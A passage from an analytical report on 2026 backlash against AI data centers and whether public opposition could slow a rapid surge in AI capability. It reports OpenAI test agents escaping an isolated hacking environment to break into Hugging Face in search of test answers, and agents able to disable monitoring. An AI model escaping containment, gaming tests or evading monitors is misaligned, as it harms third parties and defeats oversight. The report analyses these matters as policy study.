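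The industry also hoped for federal preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The House vote became a liability for Republicans. Curi reports that Democratic groups attacked them over it in swing districts, and that Democratic challengers won in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania.

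Even a successful preemption law might not have removed the main obstacle, local opposition to data centers. Trump's order said the proposed law should not override state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general changes to permitting. Zoning has long been a local power, and a member of Congress who voted to force a data center on an unwilling town would have to explain that vote to its residents. State governments could more easily override their own towns, as Texas did for Uber, but in 2026 several were moving toward restricting data centers instead.

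Companies have also tried to reduce opposition by making concessions. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay the full cost of the electricity its data centers use, to replace more water than they consume and not to seek local property tax breaks. In March several of the largest AI companies signed a White House pledge to cover the cost of their own power.

New York's order would turn such promises into a formal bargain. According to Hochul's press release, reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, a state agency will give towns a formula for deciding how much to ask of a developer, along with advice on local hiring and infrastructure. The state is also considering a fund that would make data centers pay for improvements to the grid. Construction would resume once the new standards were ready. If other states do the same, the backlash could raise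 the cost of data centers without greatly reducing how many are built.

### Resistance outside the United States

Some governments restricted data centers before ChatGPT existed. Amsterdam and Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, and Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting them around Dublin in the early 2020s. Officials worried mainly about land and electricity. Only some of these cases involved much public protest, so the restrictions were partly ordinary planning.

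Newer restrictions have come with more open hostility to AI. Luccioni and LaCroix list Thailand and the city of Hamilton, Ontario, among the places that have temporarily halted data center construction, and *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports moratoriums in many jurisdictions around the world. Luccioni and LaCroix also mention protests against AI in India, Britain and France. A few opponents have turned to sabotage. Activists threw balloons filled with acid at a data center under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals in Montreal attacked Mila, a research institute, leaving graffiti calling for people to burn data centers.

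The new moratoriums may end as the older ones did, with data centers allowed again under conditions. Singapore began accepting applications again in 2022, but only for limited capacity and only from companies that met strict efficiency standards. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator reopened the grid to new data centers on condition that they provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand.

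## How much the data center restrictions slow AI

Opponents stopped dozens of American data center projects in 2026, but AI companies have so far lost much less computing power than one would expect from the headline figures. Many of the projects were only proposals, and most of the capacity due to open in 2027 was already under construction when the strictest restrictions began.

### Opposed, delayed, canceled and lost

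Journalists often confuse four quantities: projects that people oppose, projects that run late, projects that developers give up, and computing capacity that AI companies would otherwise have had. Suppose a company wants one campus of 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and applies in three counties to improve its chances. Residents object in all three. One county refuses, another postpones its decision for a year, and the third approves the campus on schedule. Residents have opposed 3 gigawatts of projects, of which 1 gigawatt is delayed and 1 is canceled, but the company still has the 1 gigawatt it wanted.

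Developers propose far more data centers than they will build. SemiAnalysis, an industry analyst that sells forecasts of data center construction, reports that large users have asked American grids for more than 1,000 gigawatts. It considers the vast majority of these requests highly speculative, because some developers announce projects before they have financing, a grid study or equipment. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* reports that local opposition stopped 25 projects in 2025, with at least 4.7 gigawatts of planned capacity. That was less than 1 percent of the capacity in requests waiting at the end of the year.

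### What the trackers count

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) puts the second-quarter figures at 45 projects and $68 billion. Neither total separates blocked projects from delayed ones, so a data center that opens six months late counts as much as one that never opens. According to Gizmodo, Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a company that researches AI and tests AI systems for weaknesses. It publishes summaries for free and sells the project-level data.

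Relae, a climate services company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts only cancellations. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. The two trackers measure different things, so the drop from 45 to 16 doesn't mean that opposition faded over the summer. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) values the 16 projects at $64 billion. Local governments formally rejected seven of them, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five. Developers who blame local opposition may also have had trouble finding a tenant or a power supply.

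Johnson's article gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which is impossible if the third quarter alone came to $64 billion. The correct figure is almost certainly $271 billion, which includes stalled projects as well as cancelled ones.

Heatmap Pro, a market intelligence service, estimates about twice Relae's value for the same quarter. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that developers canceled at least $260 billion of investment in the first nine months of the year after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September. Its researchers survey public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and think they are undercounting because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. By their count, roughly $1 trillion of investment faces meaningful opposition, and about half the projects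 that met a backlash in 2026 were canceled.

Relae's canceled projects were worth an average of $4 billion each, so a few decisions about what counts as canceled, or canceled because of opposition, could explain much of the gap. All three organizations also have a business reason to draw attention to the conflict. But the larger problem is that the dollar figures count announced spending. According to Heatmap News, the largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026. The $260 billion of cancellations didn't necessarily cut that by a third, because developers would have spread the canceled spending over several years, and some of it would never have happened anyway.

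### Why 2027 is mostly settled

In September, SemiAnalysis estimated that local restrictions covered areas with roughly 20 gigawatts of planned data centers, but that only 1.5 gigawatts faced delay. The delayed share was small because most projects in those areas had legal protection from the new rules or wouldn't need the paused approvals until after they resumed, according to Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*. By October, the firm's estimate of delayed capacity had risen to 2.3 of about 21 gigawatts, not counting a pause on permits in Texas, Tom's Hardware reports.

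Barkin and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis just before the November elections, expected 33.8 gigawatts of data center capacity to open in 2027 in the 20 states with the most construction. Builders had already started on about three-quarters of it. Stopping new permits has little effect on projects that already have them, so even if every unstarted project in those states were delayed, only about 8 gigawatts would open late.

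The firm expected 62.2 gigawatts to open nationwide in 2028, most of which hadn't been started. Barkin and colleagues looked at 13 states with 43.5 of those gigawatts. If candidates who favored a pause won in every state where they were running, those states would hold about 30 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2028. If the less restrictive candidates won, the total would be 5.7 gigawatts, mostly in Ohio and Oregon, where both candidates supported a pause. A pause wouldn't necessarily delay all of this capacity. A project falls behind only if it still needs a permit that the state has stopped issuing and the pause lasts longer than the slack in its schedule.

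The results were much closer to the 30-gigawatt scenario, largely because of Texas. The state accounts for 41.3 percent of the capacity in the 13 states, or about 18 gigawatts, according to *SemiAnalysis深度：11月选举如何影响算力增量？* (2026), a summary of the analysis on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states, with 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counts 12 such states, including some where the candidate was only leading at publication. Thomas, who works for Cleanview, a company that sells data on these projects, argues that the vote did not end the boom. The governors promised pauses and new rules, not permanent bans, and he considers the 56.7 gigawatts under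 construction nationwide less at risk. His 158.6 gigawatts isn't comparable to SemiAnalysis's 30 gigawatts, because his figure covers everything developers have planned, while SemiAnalysis counts only the capacity it expects to open in one year.

### The Texas freeze

Texas restricted both grid connections and environmental permits for data centers. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) during an audit of the proposed projects. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) describes the audit's initial scope. Developers could still have avoided the grid by building their own gas plants, but on September 21 Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers, including the air permits required for such plants and the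 stormwater permits required for construction sites.

Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, reports that some permits cleared through the state agency's automated filing system during the pause. In response, the agency suspended 17 construction approvals and required paper applications. Abbott then lost the election, and by November 16 the agency was issuing permits again. One of the first went to a gas plant of about 750 megawatts for a $24 billion data center that SpaceX plans to build.

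The audit continued after the freeze on permits ended. By November 5, ERCOT had responses on 433 of the 465 large power users it had asked about. It plans to publish its findings on December 10, and state regulators plan to discuss them a week later. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and can then replace Abbott's orders with the moratorium she promised. Bills passed in the spring session would generally take effect on September 1, so a pause that lasted until then could run more than seven months.

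Estimates of how much data center capacity a Texas pause would delay vary widely. Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026) reports that the energy research firm BloombergNEF warned in August that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts. *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the energy consultancy Rystad Energy, estimates that a new pause lasting until September 2027 would delay only about 3 gigawatts. The larger figure probably includes many projects that would have been late or would never have opened anyway. Rystad starts from the capacity it expects to open, and says that only 16 percent of that still needs approval.

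Forecasts that assume no pause differ by more than the delay Rystad estimates. Rystad expects the United States to add 121 gigawatts from 2027 to 2030, with 72 in 2027 and 2028 and 49 in 2029 and 2030. SemiAnalysis expects at least 96 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028. The firms may define capacity differently, but the gap is at least 24 gigawatts, and 24 is eight times the delay that Rystad attributes to Texas. If construction falls short of SemiAnalysis's forecast in 2028, that alone won't show that the backlash succeeded.

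### How far behind compute would fall

The effect of a delay on AI depends on how fast computing power is growing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, total installed computing power will soon grow at about the same rate.

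Suppose that total compute grows by a factor *g* each year and that a share *s* of one year's additions arrives late. The year's additions would have made up 1 − 1/*g* of the total at the end of the year. The number of years by which compute falls behind is therefore

−ln(1 − *s*(1 − 1/*g*)) ÷ ln *g*.

If 15 of the 62.2 gigawatts due in 2028 slip into 2029, *s* is 0.24. With *g* at 2.5, total compute at the end of 2028 is about 14 percent lower than it would have been, or two months behind. The table applies the same formula to other delays, including Rystad's 3 gigawatts, as if all of that capacity had been due in 2028.

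| Capacity that slips past 2028 | Share of the year's additions | Shortfall in total compute | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gigawatts | 5% | 3% | 12 days |
| 5.7 gigawatts | 9% | 5% | 3 weeks |
| 15 gigawatts | 24% | 14% | 2 months |
| 30 gigawatts | 48% | 29% | 4.5 months |

The result for 15 gigawatts doesn't change much with the growth rate. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the lag would be about 2.5 months.

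The calculation assumes that a gigawatt provides the same amount of compute at every site and that no one builds extra capacity elsewhere to make up for late projects. It also treats American additions as the world total. SemiAnalysis expects about 50 gigawatts worldwide in 2027, and the 33.8 due in the leading American states are about two-thirds of that. If the proportion is the same in 2028, delaying 15 gigawatts would put the world's compute about six weeks behind.

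Compute would catch up if the late projects opened in 2029 and nothing else slipped. If 24 percent of each year's planned additions never opened, total compute would settle at about 76 percent of what it would have been, or 3.6 months behind, as long as planned additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year. To hold AI back by more than that, opponents would have to block a growing share of new capacity.

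### Where blocked projects go

Some of the capacity that opponents block will open somewhere else. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes developers moving to neighboring districts with weaker protections, including one that moved across the state line after its project met resistance in Memphis. The institute also points out that a data center in one town can raise electric bills for everyone served by the same utility. A town that bans data centers may therefore still pay higher bills while its neighbor collects the tax revenue.

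Moving out of Texas is harder. No neighboring state could easily absorb 18 gigawatts, and a developer who gives up a site loses its place in line for a grid connection and may wait years for another. Many developers would do better to wait out a pause of a few months. Restrictions should therefore displace the most projects when they are local or look permanent.

Companies could also build abroad. If chips are scarcer than buildings, a company that can't open a data center in Ohio can install the same chips overseas, and the world's compute hardly changes. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would halt construction nationwide and ban exports of AI chips to any country without similar protections, including China, according to his office's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. If enforced, the export ban would block the most obvious way around an American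 moratorium, although buyers could still turn to chips made elsewhere.

Displacement can also change how a data center gets its power. Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* that the insurance broker Howden found data centers' demand for power is growing 19 percent a year while the grid grows 2 percent. As a result, technology companies are turning to their own gas plants. Thomas expects the new governors to restrict these plants too, because the plants need air permits and governors often control the offices that issue them.

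### Power equipment and other limits

Data centers were often late before most of the moratoriums began. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late. Sightline, the research firm behind that figure, was tracking only nine cancellations in February 2026. An expert quoted by CIO Dive says power and electrical equipment are the main cause of construction delays, since a new site may need its own transmission line or power plant.

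These delays can overlap. Suppose a developer must wait 18 months for transformers and the state pauses permits for 12. If both waits begin together, the pause doesn't delay the project. If the developer can't order transformers until it has a permit, the pause adds the full 12 months. A moratorium can therefore cause less delay during an equipment shortage than it would if manufacturers caught up with demand.

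KPMG reports that data center construction spending reached a record in July 2026, 57 percent higher than a year earlier. But this is a poor measure of the restrictions' effect, because July's spending was for projects approved months or years before, and the Texas freeze hadn't begun. Any effect on projects due in 2028 should appear first in new permits and construction starts.

### Investors and the November market fall

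Restrictions could also slow construction by frightening investors. A lender who thinks a state might stop issuing permits may charge more, or refuse to lend until a developer has every approval. BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas audit could cost projects up to $15 billion, or about $300 million for each gigawatt delayed. If the gas plant at SpaceX's Texas site is large enough to power the whole data center, that project will cost about $32 billion per gigawatt, so the delay would add roughly 1 percent. A large technology company can easily afford that, but a small developer who has borrowed to buy land and hasn't yet found a tenant may not.

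An idle data center is also less of a burden to its owner than the finished nuclear plants at Seabrook and Shoreham were while they waited for licenses. Chips are a large part of a data center's cost, and the owner can install them elsewhere or delay buying them.

People disagree about whether the elections caused the stock market's fall in November 2026. The explanation is plausible because voters had just chosen governors who promised to pause construction. But they had also given Democrats both houses of Congress, and investors may have been worried about taxes or other regulation. The chip company Nvidia also had a crisis that month, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, November 2026).

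Hinojosa's victory is a better test than the market as a whole, because few people had expected the race to be close. If investors feared the restrictions, shares in companies with unbuilt projects in Texas should have fallen further the morning after the vote than shares in similar companies building elsewhere. But a lower share price slows AI only if it leads companies to cut spending or makes it harder for them to borrow.

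Lenders may care more about the politics than the vote. Mesa reports that analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen think Democrats will press Hinojosa to take a harder line because Abbott decided to resume permits after losing. That would make an early deal with developers less likely.

### From compute to capability

Adding less new compute need not slow AI progress by the same amount, because the chips already installed keep running and their owners decide how to use them. A company short of compute could raise its prices or limit free use to protect its research. Or it could put paying customers first, leaving less compute for research, as Leicht described.

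The most advanced models need large clusters of chips, but these clusters make up a small part of total data center capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists Colossus 2, the largest in operation, at an estimated 946 megawatts. The capacity due in the leading American states in 2027 would be enough for about 35 data centers of that size. AI companies could therefore train much larger models than today's even if many of the data centers planned for 2028 were late. A single company could be affected more, since a pause that delayed its one giant campus might disrupt its plans for the next model while rivals stayed on schedule.

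Companies can also get more computing power from existing data centers by replacing old chips with better ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, November 2026). It attributes the gain largely to newer chips and expects the pace to slow. A moratorium on new data centers doesn't stop such upgrades, though the newest chips often need more power and cooling than an old building can supply.

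Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Suppose they double what researchers can do with each chip every year, while the amount of compute grows 2.5-fold. Together, these gains multiply what researchers can do by five each year. A 14 percent shortfall in compute would then put AI about five weeks behind, compared with two months if only compute were growing.

That assumes researchers would find better algorithms just as quickly with less compute. They would probably be slower, because they test new ideas by running experiments on the same scarce chips, although a shortage would also give them more reason to look for methods that need less compute. If algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute, it would be delayed by the same two months.

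## Whether a backlash could slow a sudden surge in AI capability

Delaying data centers slows AI only as long as AI needs new data centers to improve, and it might not need them during a capability surge. In such a surge, AI systems would become good enough at AI research to build better successors, the successors would do the research faster still, and years of progress would arrive within months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on a surge driven by software alone. A company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips and buildings take years.

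### What a surge would look like

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought say it is more likely than not that a century of technological progress will happen in under ten years once AI can do the work of human researchers. They imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in a decade. The atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. But people wouldn't think any faster, and many institutions would keep to their old schedules.

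MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold. Each year, companies have about 2.5 times as much compute for running AI and get about 10 times as much work from a given amount. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so they estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in total effort. They see a roughly even chance that AI software will improve itself at an accelerating rate. Even without that, and with no growth in the compute used for training, they expect AI research effort to grow about 10 million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. But this cautious case assumes that the compute for running AI doubles every year, so it doesn't apply if opponents stop companies from installing more chips.

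In *AI 2027* (April 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues gave a month-by-month description of a faster surge. Their fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its own AI to search for better algorithms. The table compares the speed of that search with what human researchers could manage alone.

| Date in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic progress | Public response |
|---|---|---|
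| Late 2026 | About 2 times | 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| March 2027 | 4 times | None, because OpenBrain keeps its new model to itself |
| July 2027 | More than 10 times | OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, and 60 percent of the public disapprove of the company |
| September 2027 | 50 times | None, because the next model is secret too |
| October 2027 | 50 times or more | A whistleblower goes to the press and Congress issues subpoenas |

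In one of the scenario's two endings, AI that far surpasses people at every mental task arrives in December. The public dislikes AI from the start, but it learns of the most dangerous model only in October, seven months after OpenBrain automates its programming. Algorithmic progress is by then running at 50 times the normal speed, so about eight years' worth takes place in the two months between October and December. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought the surge could plausibly run about five times faster or slower, and 2027 was the most likely year in their forecast, not the median. The scenario illustrates how little time the public might have to react, but it isn't evidence of how a real public would behave.

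### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the company's new code by May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025. In a poll that March, the median respondent on Anthropic's research teams guessed that AI let them produce about four times as much as they would without it, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Chan and colleagues report that by August AI was completing 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent in March. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

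More output hasn't yet led to a surge in capability. People had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Experiments also need chips and time, so a researcher who writes code four times as fast doesn't make discoveries four times as fast. In July, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, noted that Anthropic put the overall speed-up of its research at well under twofold. METR guessed that a twofold speed-up could come within about a year.

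What happens after that depends on what Chan and colleagues call *r*, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and if it is below 1, progress fades. Data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

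A sudden surge in AI capability in the next few years is a serious possibility, though nobody has shown that one has begun. Many things could slow or prevent it, including training runs that last three months or more, and the available estimates rest on limited data. In August 2025, experts and experienced forecasters gave an 8 to 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, cites those forecasts, which predate everything Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026.

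### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. This was the closest thing yet to a trigger for a backlash against AI research, because the models running the agents included one that OpenAI hadn't released.

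The hacking ran from July 9 to July 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and that OpenAI identified them as its own on July 21.

Politicians responded within days. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on July 23 that lawmakers had proposed letting federal authorities halt AI models, and that six House members from both parties wanted mandatory security audits. On July 31 House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the incident, and Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for a congressional investigation the same day. In September, according to TechSpot,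 Republican Senator Josh Hawley began a subcommittee investigation and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI his own questions.

Legal action took longer. California announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16, 118 days after the company's disclosure. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop practices that the state considers unlawful and to pay $2,500 for each violation (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Nearly four months after the disclosure, the backlash had produced demands, questions and a court filing, but no binding restriction, and it hadn't stopped any training.

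OpenAI had acted sooner. On July 20 it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter controls. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. Fear of regulators may have influenced the company, but no outsider ordered the pause. By early September OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a critical cybersecurity risk, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

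Officials have reacted faster to other shocks. Germany ordered reactors shut four days after the Fukushima accident began, and California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But those officials already licensed the machines they stopped, and no American law requires a license to train an AI model. The harm at Hugging Face was also fairly mild. The agents reached five customer datasets but caused no known injuries, and a deadly incident would probably bring a faster response.

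It isn't clear how much the wider public cared. Voters turned against data centers in November, but Gallup had found widespread hostility to them in March, before the break-in.

### Noticing and organizing

For a backlash to slow a surge, people would have to notice it in time, organize in time and find a way to control development itself. Governments would have to refrain from overriding them, and the work would have to stay where the restrictions applied. If each of these five conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be about 33 percent. They aren't independent, because a frightening enough event would make several of them more likely at once. But the surge could continue if even one condition weren't met.

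People might notice a surge early. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how far AI has automated their research, employees could leak more, and a company in the middle of a surge would want to sell the results. But it would use its best systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders noticing. According to California, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

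The developer may not notice a surge either. In a letter, Representative Greg Casar's office pointed out that the Hugging Face intrusion appears to have happened several days before OpenAI knew of it. Casar asked for the agents' logs, and his office later complained that OpenAI had not released them. The public would probably learn of a surge eventually, but perhaps months after it began.

Organizing should take less time than it did with earlier technologies. Opponents of AI already had groups, lawyers and sympathetic legislators when the break-in happened, so advocates could write to Congress within ten days. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, had reported in April that hostility to AI was starting to turn violent. However, most data center opponents organized over electric bills, water and noise. A surge on chips that are already running would give neighbors no new building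 to oppose, and it might do no visible harm at first. Campaigns against harms that hadn't happened yet did poorly in the disputes that Pi and colleagues studied. Existing groups would react within weeks, but they might struggle to persuade people who oppose a local data center to oppose AI research.

### Stopping the research itself

Blocking new buildings would do little to stop a short surge. Epoch AI estimates that an AI company needs one to two years to build a data center, two to three for a very large one, and four to five for a new chip factory. Suppose that every government in the world stopped issuing permits on the day a surge began, and that builders took 18 months to finish the projects already under way. If compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, then by the end of the surge the shortfall would be:

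- nothing in a six-month surge;
- about 37 percent in a two-year surge;
- about 96 percent in a five-year surge.

These figures ignore upgrades to the chips in existing buildings, which would make the shortfalls smaller.

A laboratory can also get more compute for research by diverting it from other uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of an AI that programs better than any human on only 6 percent of its compute. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's existing compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at a similar running cost.

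Those AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments. Nobody knows yet whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data that Chan and colleagues reviewed suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Progress would depend on new hardware, and restrictions on buildings would matter much more. Such restrictions therefore work best against a slow surge, which leaves society more time to respond anyway.

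A few existing legal powers could directly restrict training or internal use. California's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It concerns how the company develops and tests models, so a court order could cover both training and internal use. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but the state would have to persuade the judge that the danger was urgent. Laws that require AI companies to report risks are less useful. According to Chan and colleagues, they either don't adequately cover a company's internal use of AI for research or don't specify what the company must measure.

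The president also has emergency powers over industry. In a 2023 order, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could also use the law to speed up a surge. In *AI 2027*, officials plan to use it to take data centers from OpenBrain's rivals and give them to OpenBrain.

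For now, the people conducting a training run are best placed to stop it quickly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory could responsibly keep expanding at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But Kahn notes that Pachocki also thought the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly was to build defenses against dangerous AI. A company that accepts both arguments could justify either stopping or speeding up.

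### Governments and rivals

A surge big enough to frighten the public would also tempt governments, because it might offer a decisive military advantage. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of such an advantage could lead rival states to threaten or take preemptive action. In *AI 2027*, the White House knows AI is unpopular and responds with job training and unemployment insurance, but it continues AI development because it fears losing to China.

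American politics in 2026 gives some reason to think a backlash could slow a sudden surge. Members of both parties targeted OpenAI, and the governors of New York and Texas froze data center permits by order, without waiting for a new law. But an official who imposes a freeze this way can usually lift it without a new law too, as Greg Abbott did within two weeks of losing his election. Pausing construction also carried little military risk compared with stopping research during a race. Governments are therefore most likely to override the public when AI capability is rising fastest.

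Even a restriction that held might not stop the work, because researchers could switch to something it didn't cover. On August 7, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI limited it to more secure research systems. Over the next week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but their increased use of other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. This example covers only one laboratory, and the restriction may still have had an effect, since the other models were presumably less useful to the researchers.

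A restriction that stopped only the leading company would delay the most advanced AI until a rival caught up. That would take about two months if the rival were two months behind and moving at the same speed. OpenBrain's Chinese rival is about that far behind but has only half as much compute, so it might take longer. A restriction on every leading American laboratory would cause a longer delay, because few other companies could quickly take their place. An agreement that covered both the United States and China would cause the longest delay.

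### How much of a surge would come first

Suppose that something countable, such as the amount of research that a company's AI systems can do, doubles ten times during a surge, growing 1,024-fold. If the doublings are evenly spaced, each takes 0.6 months in a six-month surge, 2.4 months in a two-year surge and 6 months in a five-year surge. The table uses the formula 2^(*L*/*d*) to show how much growth would happen before a brake took effect.

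| Delay before the brake | Six-month surge | Two-year surge | Five-year surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 4 months | 102-fold | 3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 12 months | Surge is over | 32-fold | 4-fold |
| 43 months | Surge is over | Surge is over | 144-fold |

To hold growth to 8-fold, opponents would have to stop a six-month surge within about eight weeks, a two-year surge within seven months, or a five-year surge within 18 months. For comparison, California took a little under a month to suspend Cruise and about four months to sue OpenAI, and New York's moratorium came 43 months after ChatGPT's release.

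Elections would come too late for most short surges. Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years, so a six-month surge that began at a random time would have a one-in-four chance of including a congressional election. A two-year surge would include one, but the winners might take office after most of the growth was over. In a five-year surge, voters would have at least two chances to change Congress, and even a slow lawsuit might be decided in time.

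The table counts delay from the start of the surge, so any time the surge is kept secret adds to the delay. If a company hid a six-month surge for four months, even an order issued as soon as the public found out would come after 102-fold growth. But a real surge would probably speed up, with much of its growth near the end, so a brake halfway through would prevent more growth than the table shows.

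### Acting before a surge begins

Restrictions could take effect without delay if they were ready in advance. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing them now, including ways to pause particular research tasks in data centers, because a surge would outpace normal policymaking. The public might also act before a surge. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that many forecasts of AI disaster wrongly treat society as passive. He argues that expecting AI to transform the world can cause a political upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. This upheaval could redirect or stop AI, so predicting runaway AI might prevent it.

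Jedlička aims this criticism mainly at scenarios in which people lose control gradually, not at sudden surges. He thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality because it includes conflict and countries developing AI at different speeds. In that scenario, the public protests and Congress investigates, but both respond too late. His argument is still relevant because opposition can form in anticipation, as it did against American nuclear power, without a leak to trigger it.

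Even if people anticipate a surge, a backlash may not come quickly. Jedlička says that such upheavals are very hard to predict, may take years or decades to develop, and could strengthen the existing order if governments suppress them. The 2023 pause letter was an attempt to act in advance, and it failed. Since then, opponents of AI have become more organized and have won local votes, but they haven't yet secured a rule that would apply automatically when a laboratory's research sped up.

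### How a backlash could backfire

Pressure on AI companies could make them more secretive. California's complaint cites OpenAI's reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using a company's admissions against it is normal in a lawsuit, but it gives other companies a reason to publish less. If they did, outsiders would take longer to notice a surge. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, because a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by keeping quiet.

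The threat of restrictions could also make companies rush to start projects before the rules take effect. New York's moratorium spared projects whose state permit applications were already complete, which rewarded developers who had filed early. A limit on large training runs that exempted those already under way would give companies a similar incentive, which would be strongest if legislators debated the limit for months before it took effect. There is little evidence that this has happened with training.

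Public anger could lead a government to take over the research instead of stopping it. After the leak in *AI 2027*, the White House puts officials on a committee that helps manage OpenBrain, then tells the public it has established oversight. Real officials might do the same, especially if the military already depended on the company. Once the research became a military secret, state regulators, courts and journalists would find it harder to see or challenge.

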